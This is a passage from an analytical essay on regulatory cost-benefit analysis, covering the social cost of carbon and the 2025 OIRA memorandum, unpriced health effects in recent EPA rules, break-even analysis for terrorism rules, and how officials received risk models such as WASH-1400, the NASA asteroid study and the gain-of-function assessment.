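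Hahn and Ritz call this estimate crude, and it is probably too high. It assumes that agencies chose options because those options ranked first, but some agencies may have written the analysis to fit the choice. Hahn and Ritz also searched the agencies' documents for any statement that carbon had been important or decisive in a choice, and found none. Most of the 43 policies came from the Department of Energy, since EPA rarely published net benefits for the options it rejected.

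Hahn and Ritz suggest that the number mattered so little because regulators had found policies that were worthwhile even without their effect on the climate. They reject the explanation that the value was too small to matter, because carbon was a substantial share of the benefits of some rules. They also doubt that major rules always pass a cost-benefit test, since earlier studies found many that failed. The government may have adopted the number because officials thought it right to count climate damage. Hahn and Ritz add that it may have let the White House appear active on climate change, and that Congress may have tolerated it because it changed so little. This last suggestion fits Porter's theory, but Hahn and Ritz offer it only as a possibility.

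The sample also lacked the kind of rule for which the social cost of carbon should matter most, one that cuts emissions at a high cost and saves consumers little. Hahn and Ritz found a rule limiting greenhouse gases from power plants but left it out, because EPA expected the plants' owners to meet the limits without it and estimated no net benefits. When Hahn and Ritz assumed that fuel savings were worth nothing, the social cost of carbon determined the result of one of the seven analyses that had relied on those savings. It also determined the results of all three of EPA's longer-term projections for vehicle standards, which ran to 2050. The social cost of carbon can therefore change whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs, but agencies seldom issued rules in these years for which it did.

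No comparable study covers the rules since 2013, but two recent repeals are informative. On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. President Trump said this would eliminate over $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that, in EPA's own analysis, the repeal's costs exceed these savings. Agencies had by then been told not to price carbon damage, so most of the costs probably came from other effects. EPA went ahead despite the negative total, as agencies had after the three failing analyses in Hahn and Ritz's study.

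The social cost of carbon is more likely to determine the result for power plant standards. The government projects that repealing them will bring a net benefit, while Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the net cost at about $1.5 trillion, not counting the harm from dirtier air. The institute used its own modeling, so the price of carbon may not explain the whole gap. In mid-September 2026, Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) reported that EPA was about to formally rescind the standards.

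### Memorandum M-25-27

Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025 disbanded the working group again and withdrew its values. On May 5, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OIRA, issued instructions to agencies in memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). He wrote that agencies would need to monetize greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, and that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate.

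Clark gives a legal argument and an argument from uncertainty. On the law, he argues that agencies should consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and only as much as it requires. He says they should normally count only domestic effects. Clark writes that he and EPA know of no Supreme Court decision that makes agencies quantify emissions or put a dollar value on them. If an appeals court reads a statute as requiring this, he says, the agency should consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow the ruling in other cases.

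Clark writes that even when an agency has to estimate the tons of emissions, it should not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties in doing so "are too great". He argues that dollar figures would mislead the public, reduce confidence in the government, and lead officials to weigh a very uncertain benefit against more concrete costs. He lists eight sources of uncertainty, including whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, how warming affects the economy, future population and growth, new technology, and the right discount rate.

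Manski and Pindyck share Clark's worry that officials will trust a precise figure that rests on weak assumptions, and the models' disagreement in 2010 justifies that worry. But Manski recommends publishing the range, whereas Clark treats the uncertainty as a reason to report nothing in dollars. Yet Clark also says that any remaining estimates must follow the 2003 Circular A-4, under which agencies should usually report uncertainty by showing how their results change with the main assumptions.

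Clark also applies the memorandum's standard selectively. Growth, population and technology are uncertain in any long forecast, including EPA's estimate of the savings through 2055 from repealing the vehicle standards. Clark does not say how much uncertainty is too much, so an agency could not use his reasoning to decide which other long-run effects it may still put a dollar value on.

Critics reply that leaving out the number amounts to using a value of zero. Michael Greenstone told Friedman that a government can make policy as if climate change had no impacts, "but that does not make it so". EPA made the same point about its own estimates in 2023, warning that damage missing from its models implicitly counted as zero. Most of the evidence is against zero as a best guess. Even in the 2010 calculation, which included the optimistic FUND model, fewer than a quarter of the results at the central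 discount rate were zero or below.

In the memorandum, Clark tells agencies to give emissions only the minimum consideration that the law requires, so emissions lose most of their influence along with their price. If agencies were free to give the tons of emissions as much weight as they thought right, a defender of the memorandum could fairly argue that officials can weigh them without a price, as they weigh other effects that have none.

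The order of events suggests that uncertainty was not why the administration dropped the number. The January order had already condemned the calculation and told EPA to consider abolishing it. In late July, nearly three months after the memorandum, a group of scientists and economists convened by the Department of Energy published a report arguing that the social cost of carbon was too high and too uncertain. The department disbanded the group in September, and in January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had violated the law on advisory committees. Porter and Wagner would expect this sequence, in which the decision came before the supporting analysis.

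It is also a problem for the view that an estimate is as strong as the body that produced it. In 2014 GAO reported that the working group used consensus, relied on published research and disclosed its limitations. Outside reviewers later praised EPA's 2023 report, but neither assessment protected the estimates. The working group existed only because presidents wanted it, whereas Congress created the Congressional Budget Office by law and needs its estimates to enforce budget rules.

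### Where the number survives

Some American states kept using the federal values after Washington had withdrawn them. In 2020 GAO found that California, Minnesota and New York had their own estimates, based largely on the Obama administration's. States use them especially for decisions about electricity. Even in 2011, Greenstone and colleagues could point to a Colorado hearing on a utility's plan to close coal-fired plants. The idea is still spreading, or at least has not disappeared. Virginia's governor included language about the social cost of carbon in a new energy plan, as Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

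Other governments also price carbon when they assess policies, though not always by estimating damage. GAO found in 2020 that Canada and Germany used a social cost of carbon, while France and Britain used a target-consistent value. A government sets this value by deciding how far to cut emissions and then estimating the cost of avoiding the last ton needed to get there. This method avoids the dispute over how much damage warming does. Officials can use the value to find the cheapest way to meet the target, but not to judge whether the target is worth its cost, because the value depends on the target.

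## What happens to effects that get no number

Critics of the 2025 carbon memorandum said that removing an effect's price amounts to setting it at zero. That is true in the calculation of a rule's net benefits, but officials can still give the effect weight when they decide, and sometimes they do. Recent American cases suggest that how much weight they give it depends heavily on whether it supports the choice they prefer.

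### What the guidance asks for

Circular A-4 requires an agency to consider an effect even if it has no price. The agency should try to measure the effect in physical units, such as tons or hospital visits, and describe in words whatever it cannot measure. It should list these effects in a summary table and say which are the most important and why. If these effects are likely to matter, the agency should do a break-even analysis.

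Agencies need this advice often. According to OMB's reports to Congress in the early 2010s, agencies had put a money value on both benefits and costs for only about a fifth of the previous decade's major rules. Many of the other rules mainly moved money between groups, as Medicare payment rules do, so the low share overstates the problem. But *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner 2016) describes many cases in which regulators gave no money value for a rule's benefits, or gave one but called it incomplete.

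Much less is known about what officials then do. In Legal Planet's *Unanswered Questions About Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the law professor Dan Farber calls the evidence fragmentary and notes that it comes mostly from people who worked in the agencies or OIRA. He adds that nobody seems to have tested whether pricing some effects makes people neglect the others, although an experiment with ordinary readers could test this.

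An unpriced effect can be decisive, as engine durability was when EPA left a little lead in gasoline in 1985. Some effects get a price later. Lead's lasting damage to children's brains had none in 1985, but by 2008 analysts valued it by its effect on the children's future earnings.

### Why costs get a price first

The cost of obeying a rule is usually easier to estimate than the value of the harm it prevents. To estimate the cost of an air pollution limit, an analyst finds out what equipment the limit would require and how much it sells for. Companies know their own expenses and have a good reason to report them to the agency. To estimate the benefit, the analyst has to work out how much pollution the equipment removes, where the wind would have carried it, how many people would have breathed it, how many of them would have become ill or died, and what preventing those illnesses and deaths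 is worth. Each step adds uncertainty, and the people the rule will save can't send in figures because nobody knows who they are.

Estimates of easily priced costs can still be wrong. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that analysts cannot predict the cheaper methods companies will invent once a rule is in force. An agency that counts only what is easy to price will therefore tend to make new rules look worse than they are, and repeals look better. The institute found this when it studied rules that the first Trump administration was considering for repeal. Repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production looked worthwhile when only industry's savings were counted, but showed a net loss once the lost benefits were included.

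### The fuel economy ruling of 2008

One federal court has directly considered whether an agency may leave a benefit without a money value because estimates of that value vary. In 2006 NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, set fuel economy standards for pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles. Its analysis put money values on congestion, noise, crashes and energy security, but not on lower carbon dioxide emissions. NHTSA said the published values for carbon varied too widely. A group of states and environmental organizations sued.

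The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the agency in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*. The judges accepted that estimates of the value of reducing emissions varied, but wrote that the value "is certainly not zero". They also objected that NHTSA had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, including congestion and energy security. They found no reason in the record for accepting rough estimates of those effects but rejecting them for carbon.

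The court sent the rule back to the Department of Transportation, which then had to publish a number but could choose a small one. The department used $7 a ton in its next fuel economy proposal. The ruling applied only to one agency's analysis under one energy law, and appeals courts elsewhere in the country do not have to follow it.

### Soot and smog in January 2026

EPA has now taken a position on soot and smog that resembles NHTSA's position on carbon. Fine particles (soot) and ozone (the main ingredient of smog) shorten people's lives. For decades, the deaths avoided by reducing them have made up most of the monetized benefits of all federal rules combined. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), written for a rule on new gas turbines, EPA stopped putting a money value on these benefits. It said it would keep reporting tons of emissions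 and return to money values when it was confident enough in its models.

EPA's main reason was that its earlier analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected to single estimates and said the effects of pollution become harder to measure as the air gets cleaner. It also criticized its frequent practice, for smaller rules, of multiplying the tons removed by a national average benefit per ton. The average can be wrong for a particular rule, because a ton released near a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. That concern is reasonable for turbines in particular, because nobody knows where companies will build them.

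Resources for the Future replied that EPA had been reporting its uncertainty for decades. The agency's software produces a distribution for both the number of deaths avoided and their value, and when two major studies gave different estimates of how deadly soot is, EPA reported a result from each. EPA had also suggested that benefits might not count in places where the air already meets the national standard. The institute answered that the standard is a policy choice and that most evidence shows soot kills people at levels below it.

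The institute has the better argument about the analyses, but EPA has a point about publicity. When EPA tightened the national soot standard in 2024, it estimated net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032. Its press release, which Resources for the Future quotes, gave only the top of that range, with benefits of "up to $46 billion" and as much as $77 for every dollar spent. An agency worried about false precision could have fixed this by including both ends of the range.

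An EPA spokesperson said that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University who has long urged agencies to price more environmental benefits, doubts that the distinction will last in practice. He said in an NPR report carried by GBH that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs are in dollars.

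### What happened to the turbine rule

The turbine rule is the first chance to check the spokesperson's claim. It limits nitrogen oxides, which help form soot and ozone. The Biden administration's 2024 draft would have required many new turbines to use selective catalytic reduction, which breaks down nitrogen oxides by mixing ammonia into the exhaust. The final rule requires it only for large turbines that run much of the time. Reilly (2026) reported in *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards* that EPA had expected the draft to cut emissions by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, and expects the final rule to cut them by at most about 300.

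EPA gave cost as one reason for the change. Another was that some of the ammonia escapes into the air, where it too can form soot. EPA said that the extra ammonia and other pollutants were decisive in its choice against the catalysts for small and medium turbines. According to a petition by the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups asking EPA to reconsider, the final rule avoids 178 tons of ammonia in 2032 compared with the draft, but allows at least 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides. In the draft, EPA had put a dollar value on the harm from both pollutants and found that the catalysts did much more good than harm, with health benefits of $107 million to $505 million.

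Neither pollutant had a price in the final analysis, yet EPA cited the ammonia as a reason for its decision and accepted the additional nitrogen oxides. EPA therefore gave weight to at least one unpriced effect. But without prices, readers of the final analysis can't check how it weighed one pollutant against the other. The groups behind the petition want stricter limits, but their comparison uses EPA's own figures.

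EPA was much more willing to guess about costs. It lacked data on what better combustion controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of catalysts instead and noted that the result was probably too high. It also had to predict how many companies would use a weaker limit for large, efficient turbines. It had found one such turbine built in the previous five years, and assumed that companies would build two to four in each future five-year period. From these assumptions, EPA calculated that the rule would save $33.8 million to $87.0 million overall, at a 3 percent discount rate. It discussed the uncertainty in its cost estimates in one short paragraph.

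The periods also differ, because EPA counted thirty years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine but reported the additional pollution only up to 2032.

It is harder to say whether leaving out the health benefits caused EPA to weaken the rule. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush and now works at a law firm, told Axios that in recent years EPA has mostly used such figures to win support for its rules, and that he did not expect the new policy to change any rules. This fits Porter's view that agencies use numbers to defend decisions. For example, the Clean Air Act does not allow EPA to consider cost when it sets a standard like the 2024 soot standard, so EPA could use the $46 billion figure to help persuade the public but not as its legal reason.

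EPA's current leadership asked a federal appeals court to strike down that standard, arguing in part that the agency had failed to consider costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The court refused in June 2026. EPA made that argument and stopped counting the value of cleaner air within the same six months.

The turbine rule is also being challenged in court. Six environmental and health groups sued in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reported a challenge from the oil and gas industry. Holmstead told NPR that agencies have to consider both costs and benefits but that no court has told EPA exactly how. If that is right, the judges could accept health effects described in words, as long as EPA can show it considered them.

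### The repeal of vehicle standards

The repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 suggests that an effect can be neglected even when it has a price. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the economics of the repeal divides the $1.3 trillion in savings that President Trump announced into two parts but mentions no costs. A table in the rule itself lists almost $1.5 trillion in costs, as E&E News reported the next day.

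| Effect of the repeal, 2027 to 2055 | EPA's value |
|---|---|
| Cheaper new vehicles | Almost $1.1 trillion saved |
| Fewer electric vehicle chargers and related equipment | $200 billion saved |
| More spending on fuel, repairs and insurance, and more congestion and noise | Over $1.4 trillion lost |
| Less energy security, more time spent refueling, and lost "drive value" | $40 billion lost |
| Climate damage from 8.3 billion more tons of greenhouse gases | No value |
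| Illness and deaths from other pollutants | No value |

Officials left the extra spending on fuel and repairs out of the announcement, even though it had a dollar figure. Publishing a figure lets a journalist find the effect within a day, but it doesn't make anyone mention it. No reporter could have found a figure for the climate and health damage, because EPA had not calculated one.

EPA also published three scenarios that were more favorable to the repeal. If oil falls to $47 a barrel, the repeal produces a net gain of about $250 billion instead of a loss of $180 billion. EPA got larger gains by counting only the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel costs, reasoning that buyers do not fully value later savings. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports a gain of $920 billion in the most favorable scenario. It suggests that Congress could ask EPA to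 model higher oil prices as well, and to put a dollar value on the effects on health and climate.

EPA had put a dollar value on those effects in 2024, when it found that the standards for cars and heavier vehicles would bring total net benefits of about $2.3 trillion. The Congressional Research Service warns against comparing the analyses directly, because Congress has since ended tax credits for electric vehicles and EPA has changed other assumptions. Still, when EPA argued for repealing the standards, it left out an effect that had been a large part of its case for them.

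EPA's official reason for the repeal was legal and did not depend on any of these totals. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to regulate vehicles to address climate change, so the standards had to be repealed however large their net benefits were. Health and environmental groups have challenged this reading of the Act in court.

### How break-even analysis works

An analyst who cannot put a dollar value on an effect can still calculate what value would change the decision. For the turbine rule, EPA's lower estimate is that the efficient turbines built in any one year will save $14.3 million of fuel over thirty years and cost an extra $3.9 million to build, for a net saving of $10.4 million. At a 3 percent discount rate, that is worth about $530,000 a year. The same turbines will emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year than the ones companies would otherwise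 have built. Dividing $530,000 by 47 gives about $11,000 a ton, so the weaker limit for these turbines is worthwhile only if a ton does less harm than that. EPA's higher estimate of the number of turbines doubles both the savings and the pollution, so the threshold stays the same.

The 2024 draft would have removed about 8,800 tons by 2032, with health benefits of $107 million to $505 million, or roughly $12,000 to $57,000 a ton. Even the low end is slightly above the $11,000 threshold. The comparison is rough, because the harm depends on where the turbines stand and the two analyses used different discount rates. But it shows that EPA could have taken its own doubts about precision seriously without leaving health out. It would have had to argue that a ton probably does less than $11,000 of harm, a claim others could have disputed.

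The same calculation works for the vehicle repeal. In EPA's main scenario the repeal already loses money, so counting climate damage could only make the result worse. In the most favorable scenario, dividing a gain of $920 billion by 8.3 billion tons gives a break-even value of about $110 a ton. EPA's 2023 values for carbon ran from $120 to $340 a ton, so any of them would turn this gain into a loss. An official who counts only damage within the United States would use a much lower value and could reach the opposite conclusion. The most favorable result therefore depends on whose losses should count, which break-even analysis cannot determine.

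### Rules against terrorism

American officials have relied on break-even analysis most for rules against terrorism, where nobody could estimate the chance of an attack. The Department of Homeland Security could say fairly well what a security measure would cost. To calculate the benefit, it would have needed to multiply three quantities: the yearly chance of an attack, the loss an attack would cause, and the share of attacks the measure would stop. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even chance:

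chance of an attack = yearly cost ÷ (loss from an attack × share of attacks stopped)

Suppose a screening program costs $200 million a year, an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and the program would stop half of all attacks. The program breaks even if the chance of an attack is 4 percent a year, or one attack every 25 years. An official might find that believable. But if the program would stop only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to 20 percent, or one attack every five years. The threshold depends as much on a guess about the program's effectiveness as on the damage an attack would cause, even though it looks like a fact about terrorism.

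Willis and LaTourrette (2008) examined a real case in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The department planned to require passports or similar documents from travelers entering the United States by land from Canada and Mexico, including Americans, many of whom had been able to cross without one. Using a model built for insurers, which estimated terrorism losses at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, Willis and LaTourrette calculated that the requirement would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by 7 to 13 percent. The required reduction would be 14 to 26 percent if the true risk was half as high, and about 3.5 to 6.6 percent if it was twice as high.

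Officials could see from these figures what they would have to believe to justify the rule, but the figures were little help in deciding whether it was true. Nobody had measured how much checking passports at a land border reduces terrorism, so supporters of the rule could call 7 percent modest and opponents could call 26 percent absurd. With this analysis, officials had to guess the effect of the rule instead of the chance of an attack, and the evidence for that was no better. The requirement took effect in 2009.

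Break-even analysis was more informative about full-body scanners at airports. Stewart and Mueller (2011), two critics of American security spending, studied them in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners for Airline Passenger Security Screening*. They expected the scanners to cost $1.2 billion a year and assumed that a successful bombing would cause $2 billion to $50 billion in losses. They also assumed that the scanners would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 percent, since other security measures would already stop many attackers. On average, the scanners were worth their cost only if, without them, more than one attack every two years would have succeeded from an American airport. Successful attacks had been far rarer than that even before the scanners arrived, so a reader could doubt that they were worth the money without a precise forecast.

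A defender of the scanners, which the government kept using, could reply that the assumed reduction in risk was too low. If the scanners reduced the risk by half, the threshold would fall to about one attack every ten years. This objection is fair, and anyone can make it using the published formula.

The method helps when the threshold is far from any value someone could reasonably believe, or when there is evidence about the quantity left open. It helps less when the threshold falls among values that informed people already argue about. It can also mislead when an agency chooses which quantity to leave open. An agency can produce a reassuringly low threshold for the chance of an attack by assuming that a measure is very effective, and readers may not notice that the threshold is low mainly because of that assumption. A table showing the threshold at several levels of effectiveness would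 make the assumption's effect harder to hide.

Masur and Posner go further and would have agencies publish a best guess, based on their officials' experience, even when the science is poor. They expect the guesses to improve as agencies compare them with later evidence. This is sensible for a pollutant, because researchers can keep counting illnesses after a rule takes effect. It is less promising for attacks that happen once in several decades. An agency that guesses a yearly chance of 1 percent and then sees ten years without an attack has learned very little, because there would be about a 60 percent chance of seeing the same thing if the true yearly chance were 5 percent.

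## How governments received earlier models of catastrophe

The analyses of rules against terrorism left readers to guess how likely an attack was. In four other cases, officials received a formal model of the disaster itself.

| Disaster | Who asked for the model | Headline result | Uncertainty in the published result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident (1975) | US Atomic Energy Commission | One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years | A factor of 5 on probabilities, in notes under charts | The regulator praised the summary, disowned it in 1979, and later adopted the method |
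| Asteroid impact (2003) | NASA | A search for 90 percent of hazardous objects at least 140 meters wide is worth its cost | A range of costs for different search systems | Congress made the target law but provided little money |
| Pandemic from a modified virus (2016) | US National Institutes of Health | Some changes make a virus at least 5 to 10 times as risky | Mostly relative risks, with no firm baseline | An advisory board proposed extra review for a few experiments |
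| Banking crisis (2010) | Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Making crises 1 percentage point less likely each year is worth 0.6 percent of output a year | A crisis costs from 20 to over 100 percent of a year's output | Regulators raised capital requirements |

### Reactors and meteors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* began under its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, traces the study to officials' wish to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. A 1957 government study had estimated how much damage a large accident could do, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability. By March 1972, according to Wellock, the commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering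 professor at MIT, to try. The commission also told Congress that the work would help it decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident.

No American commercial reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a system to the faulty valves, pumps and human errors that could cause it. The team multiplied the probabilities along each path, then added the results for every path that ended in a melted core.

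The multiplication is only right if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor needs at least one of two backup pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both at once, such as a fire, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. Engineers call these common cause failures. Because they are rare, their probability is hard to estimate.

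The team finished in October 1975, after three years and about $4 million. By then the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the regulation of reactors. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, it estimated the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year. It said a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population center.

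This comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident. Another table in the same summary describes an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year and would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the meteor comparison. The uncertainty was also easy to miss, because notes under the charts said that the probabilities could be five times too high or too low, but the text gave the meteor comparison without a range.

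The NRC repeated the comparisons in its press release, saying that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Its chairman called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act two months later, although the timing alone does not show that the report changed any votes.

### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study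 had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They blamed poor data, weak statistics and an inadequate treatment of common cause failures.

Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. Operators improvised during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, for example, but the study did not account for that kind of adaptability. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by less than a factor of four. Lewis did not take a side. He answered "That's exactly right" when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked whether the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure it.

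The reviewers criticized the executive summary most harshly. They called it a poor description of the report and noted that policymakers and the public read it far more than any other part. Readers could not correct the summary's impression by turning to the full study, because even experts had trouble following a calculation from start to finish.

The NRC accepted the criticism. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent a statement to three congressional committee chairmen. In it, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method, including in licensing. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. The commission would also send the Lewis review to anyone who asked for a copy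 of the study.

This was close to what Manski would want from an agency that had published a figure with too much confidence. But the staff missed the distinction between a bad total and a good method. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a small loss of coolant and operator errors. Rasmussen's team had identified both as large contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding. Officials had quoted the study's estimate of total risk, its least reliable part, and paid too little attention to its ranking of dangers, which was more reliable and more useful.

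The accident also cast some doubt on the total. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in that time was about 1.5 percent. A single accident is weak evidence, and this one was only a partial melt, but it would have been more likely if the true rate was higher.

The commissions that investigated Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections. The NRC also began to check its models against events that had nearly become disasters. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the NRC's 1982 study screened 19,400 reports from plants and found 52 events between 1969 and 1979 that had significantly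 raised the risk of core damage. In a later history of WASH-1400, two senior NRC officials call risk assessment "one of our most powerful tools".

Wellock thinks the method recovered because people had stopped using it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. An engineer deciding which valve to fix needs to know which failures matter most, and a model can often show this even if its estimate of total risk is wrong. In an early example from the NRC, Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves was the largest source of meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the problem had already been dealt with at the affected reactors.

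### A target for asteroids

NASA asked for its asteroid study because an earlier search was on its way to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometer wide, which are large enough to do damage worldwide. According to NASA's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017), the agency set up a team in August 2002 to find out whether to look for smaller objects too. Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory chaired the team of 12 scientists.

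NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) simulated how quickly different telescopes would find asteroids, allowing for bad weather and bright skies. It then compared each system's cost with the value of avoiding surprise impacts. A catalog of asteroids shows that most known objects will miss the Earth, and it could give decades of warning about one that will hit.

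The team recommended finding 90 percent of the potentially hazardous objects at least 140 meters wide, in a search that would start in 2008 and could finish by 2028. It estimated the cost at $236 million to $397 million, depending on the system and the speed, and found that the benefits of every system greatly exceeded its cost. The exact odds mattered little, probably because the search had to save so few lives to justify its cost. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million, a search that costs $400 million over 20 years breaks even if it saves an average of two lives a year worldwide. This leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which a government would have to pay only if the search found one on course to hit.

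In a news release that Universe Today reprinted, NASA called the findings preliminary and said it would need much more detailed work before any decision to extend the search.

Congress went further in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. It told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by the end of 2020. The size and percentage match the team's recommendation so closely that lawmakers almost certainly took them from it. But they set the deadline years before the team's date of 2028 and did not fund a new search. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not afford to start one, and by the deadline it had found only about 40 percent of the objects. In 2022 NASA committed to building a space telescope for the search, NEO Surveyor, for about $1.2 billion and launching it by June 2028.

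The model therefore changed the law within about two years but took much longer to affect the budget. Once Congress had set a target, officials no longer needed to agree on the chance of an impact, because they could measure progress by counting asteroids. The target also made the delay visible. An agency can ignore an expected loss without anyone noticing, but in 2020 anyone could see that NASA was less than halfway to the target.

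### Viruses without a baseline

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful in mammals. People were alarmed that two research groups had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and accidents at federal laboratories that year had added to their concern. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's virus research, hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the experiments' risks and benefits. The assessment's main reader was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel that had also advised on its design.

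Gryphon divided the risk of an accident into the chance that someone becomes infected, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. Almost no data existed on how often laboratory accidents start this chain of events. Casagrande (2016) stressed in a presentation to the board, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, that the study measured the change in risk when researchers work with a modified virus instead of a natural one.

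A relative risk is hard to use without a baseline. A tenfold increase can raise the yearly chance of a pandemic from one in a billion to one in 100 million, or from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and a government might reasonably ignore the first increase but forbid research that caused the second. The relative risk also depends on which natural virus is used for comparison. For pandemic flu, Gryphon's summary used the 1918 virus, which is so dangerous that no modification made it much riskier. An official could easily have found this reassuring, but the same experiments would have seemed riskier if compared with a milder strain.

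Gryphon Scientific's report ran to about a thousand pages, and probably few people read all of it. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to comment, and analyzed only the chapter on accidents.

Both sides criticized the study when the board met in January 2016, according to the minutes from NSABB (2016). Tom Inglesby, who ran a center for health security, said the 1918 virus should not set the level of acceptable risk, and that the study's account of the benefits mostly reflected the opinions of people who favored the research. Gryphon's staff acknowledged getting little response when they tried to interview scientists who used only safer alternatives. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done one of the ferret experiments, objected that the study ignored the extra precautions at laboratories like his own.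 He also called any estimate of absolute risk hypothetical, because no one had recorded a laboratory infection with the viruses in question.

In its May 2016 draft report, the board's working group called the analysis thorough and generally well done, but listed many of the same weaknesses. It warned that a twofold difference in risk probably fell within the margin of error, and regretted that Gryphon had not quantified the benefits (NSABB, 2016). Without a common unit for risks and benefits, the group could not subtract one from the other, so it used the analysis to sort experiments instead.

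NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) proposed an extra review for experiments that could produce a virus both highly contagious and highly virulent. Reviewers would judge whether each experiment's benefits justified its risks, without a numerical limit. NSABB thought some experiments should not go ahead at all. It also suggested that the government collect data on laboratory accidents, the input Gryphon had most lacked. In December 2017 the government adopted a similar review process and NIH lifted the pause. President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, while officials wrote another policy.

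The board seems to have used the model conceptually, to separate a few worrying experiments from many routine ones. Even this influence is uncertain, because the dispute began with experiments that made a virulent virus more contagious, and the board might have chosen those two traits without the thousand-page analysis. Gryphon probably helped the board more in ruling out experiments, such as work on weakened vaccine strains, which the group did not consider a significant risk.

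### What a banking crisis costs

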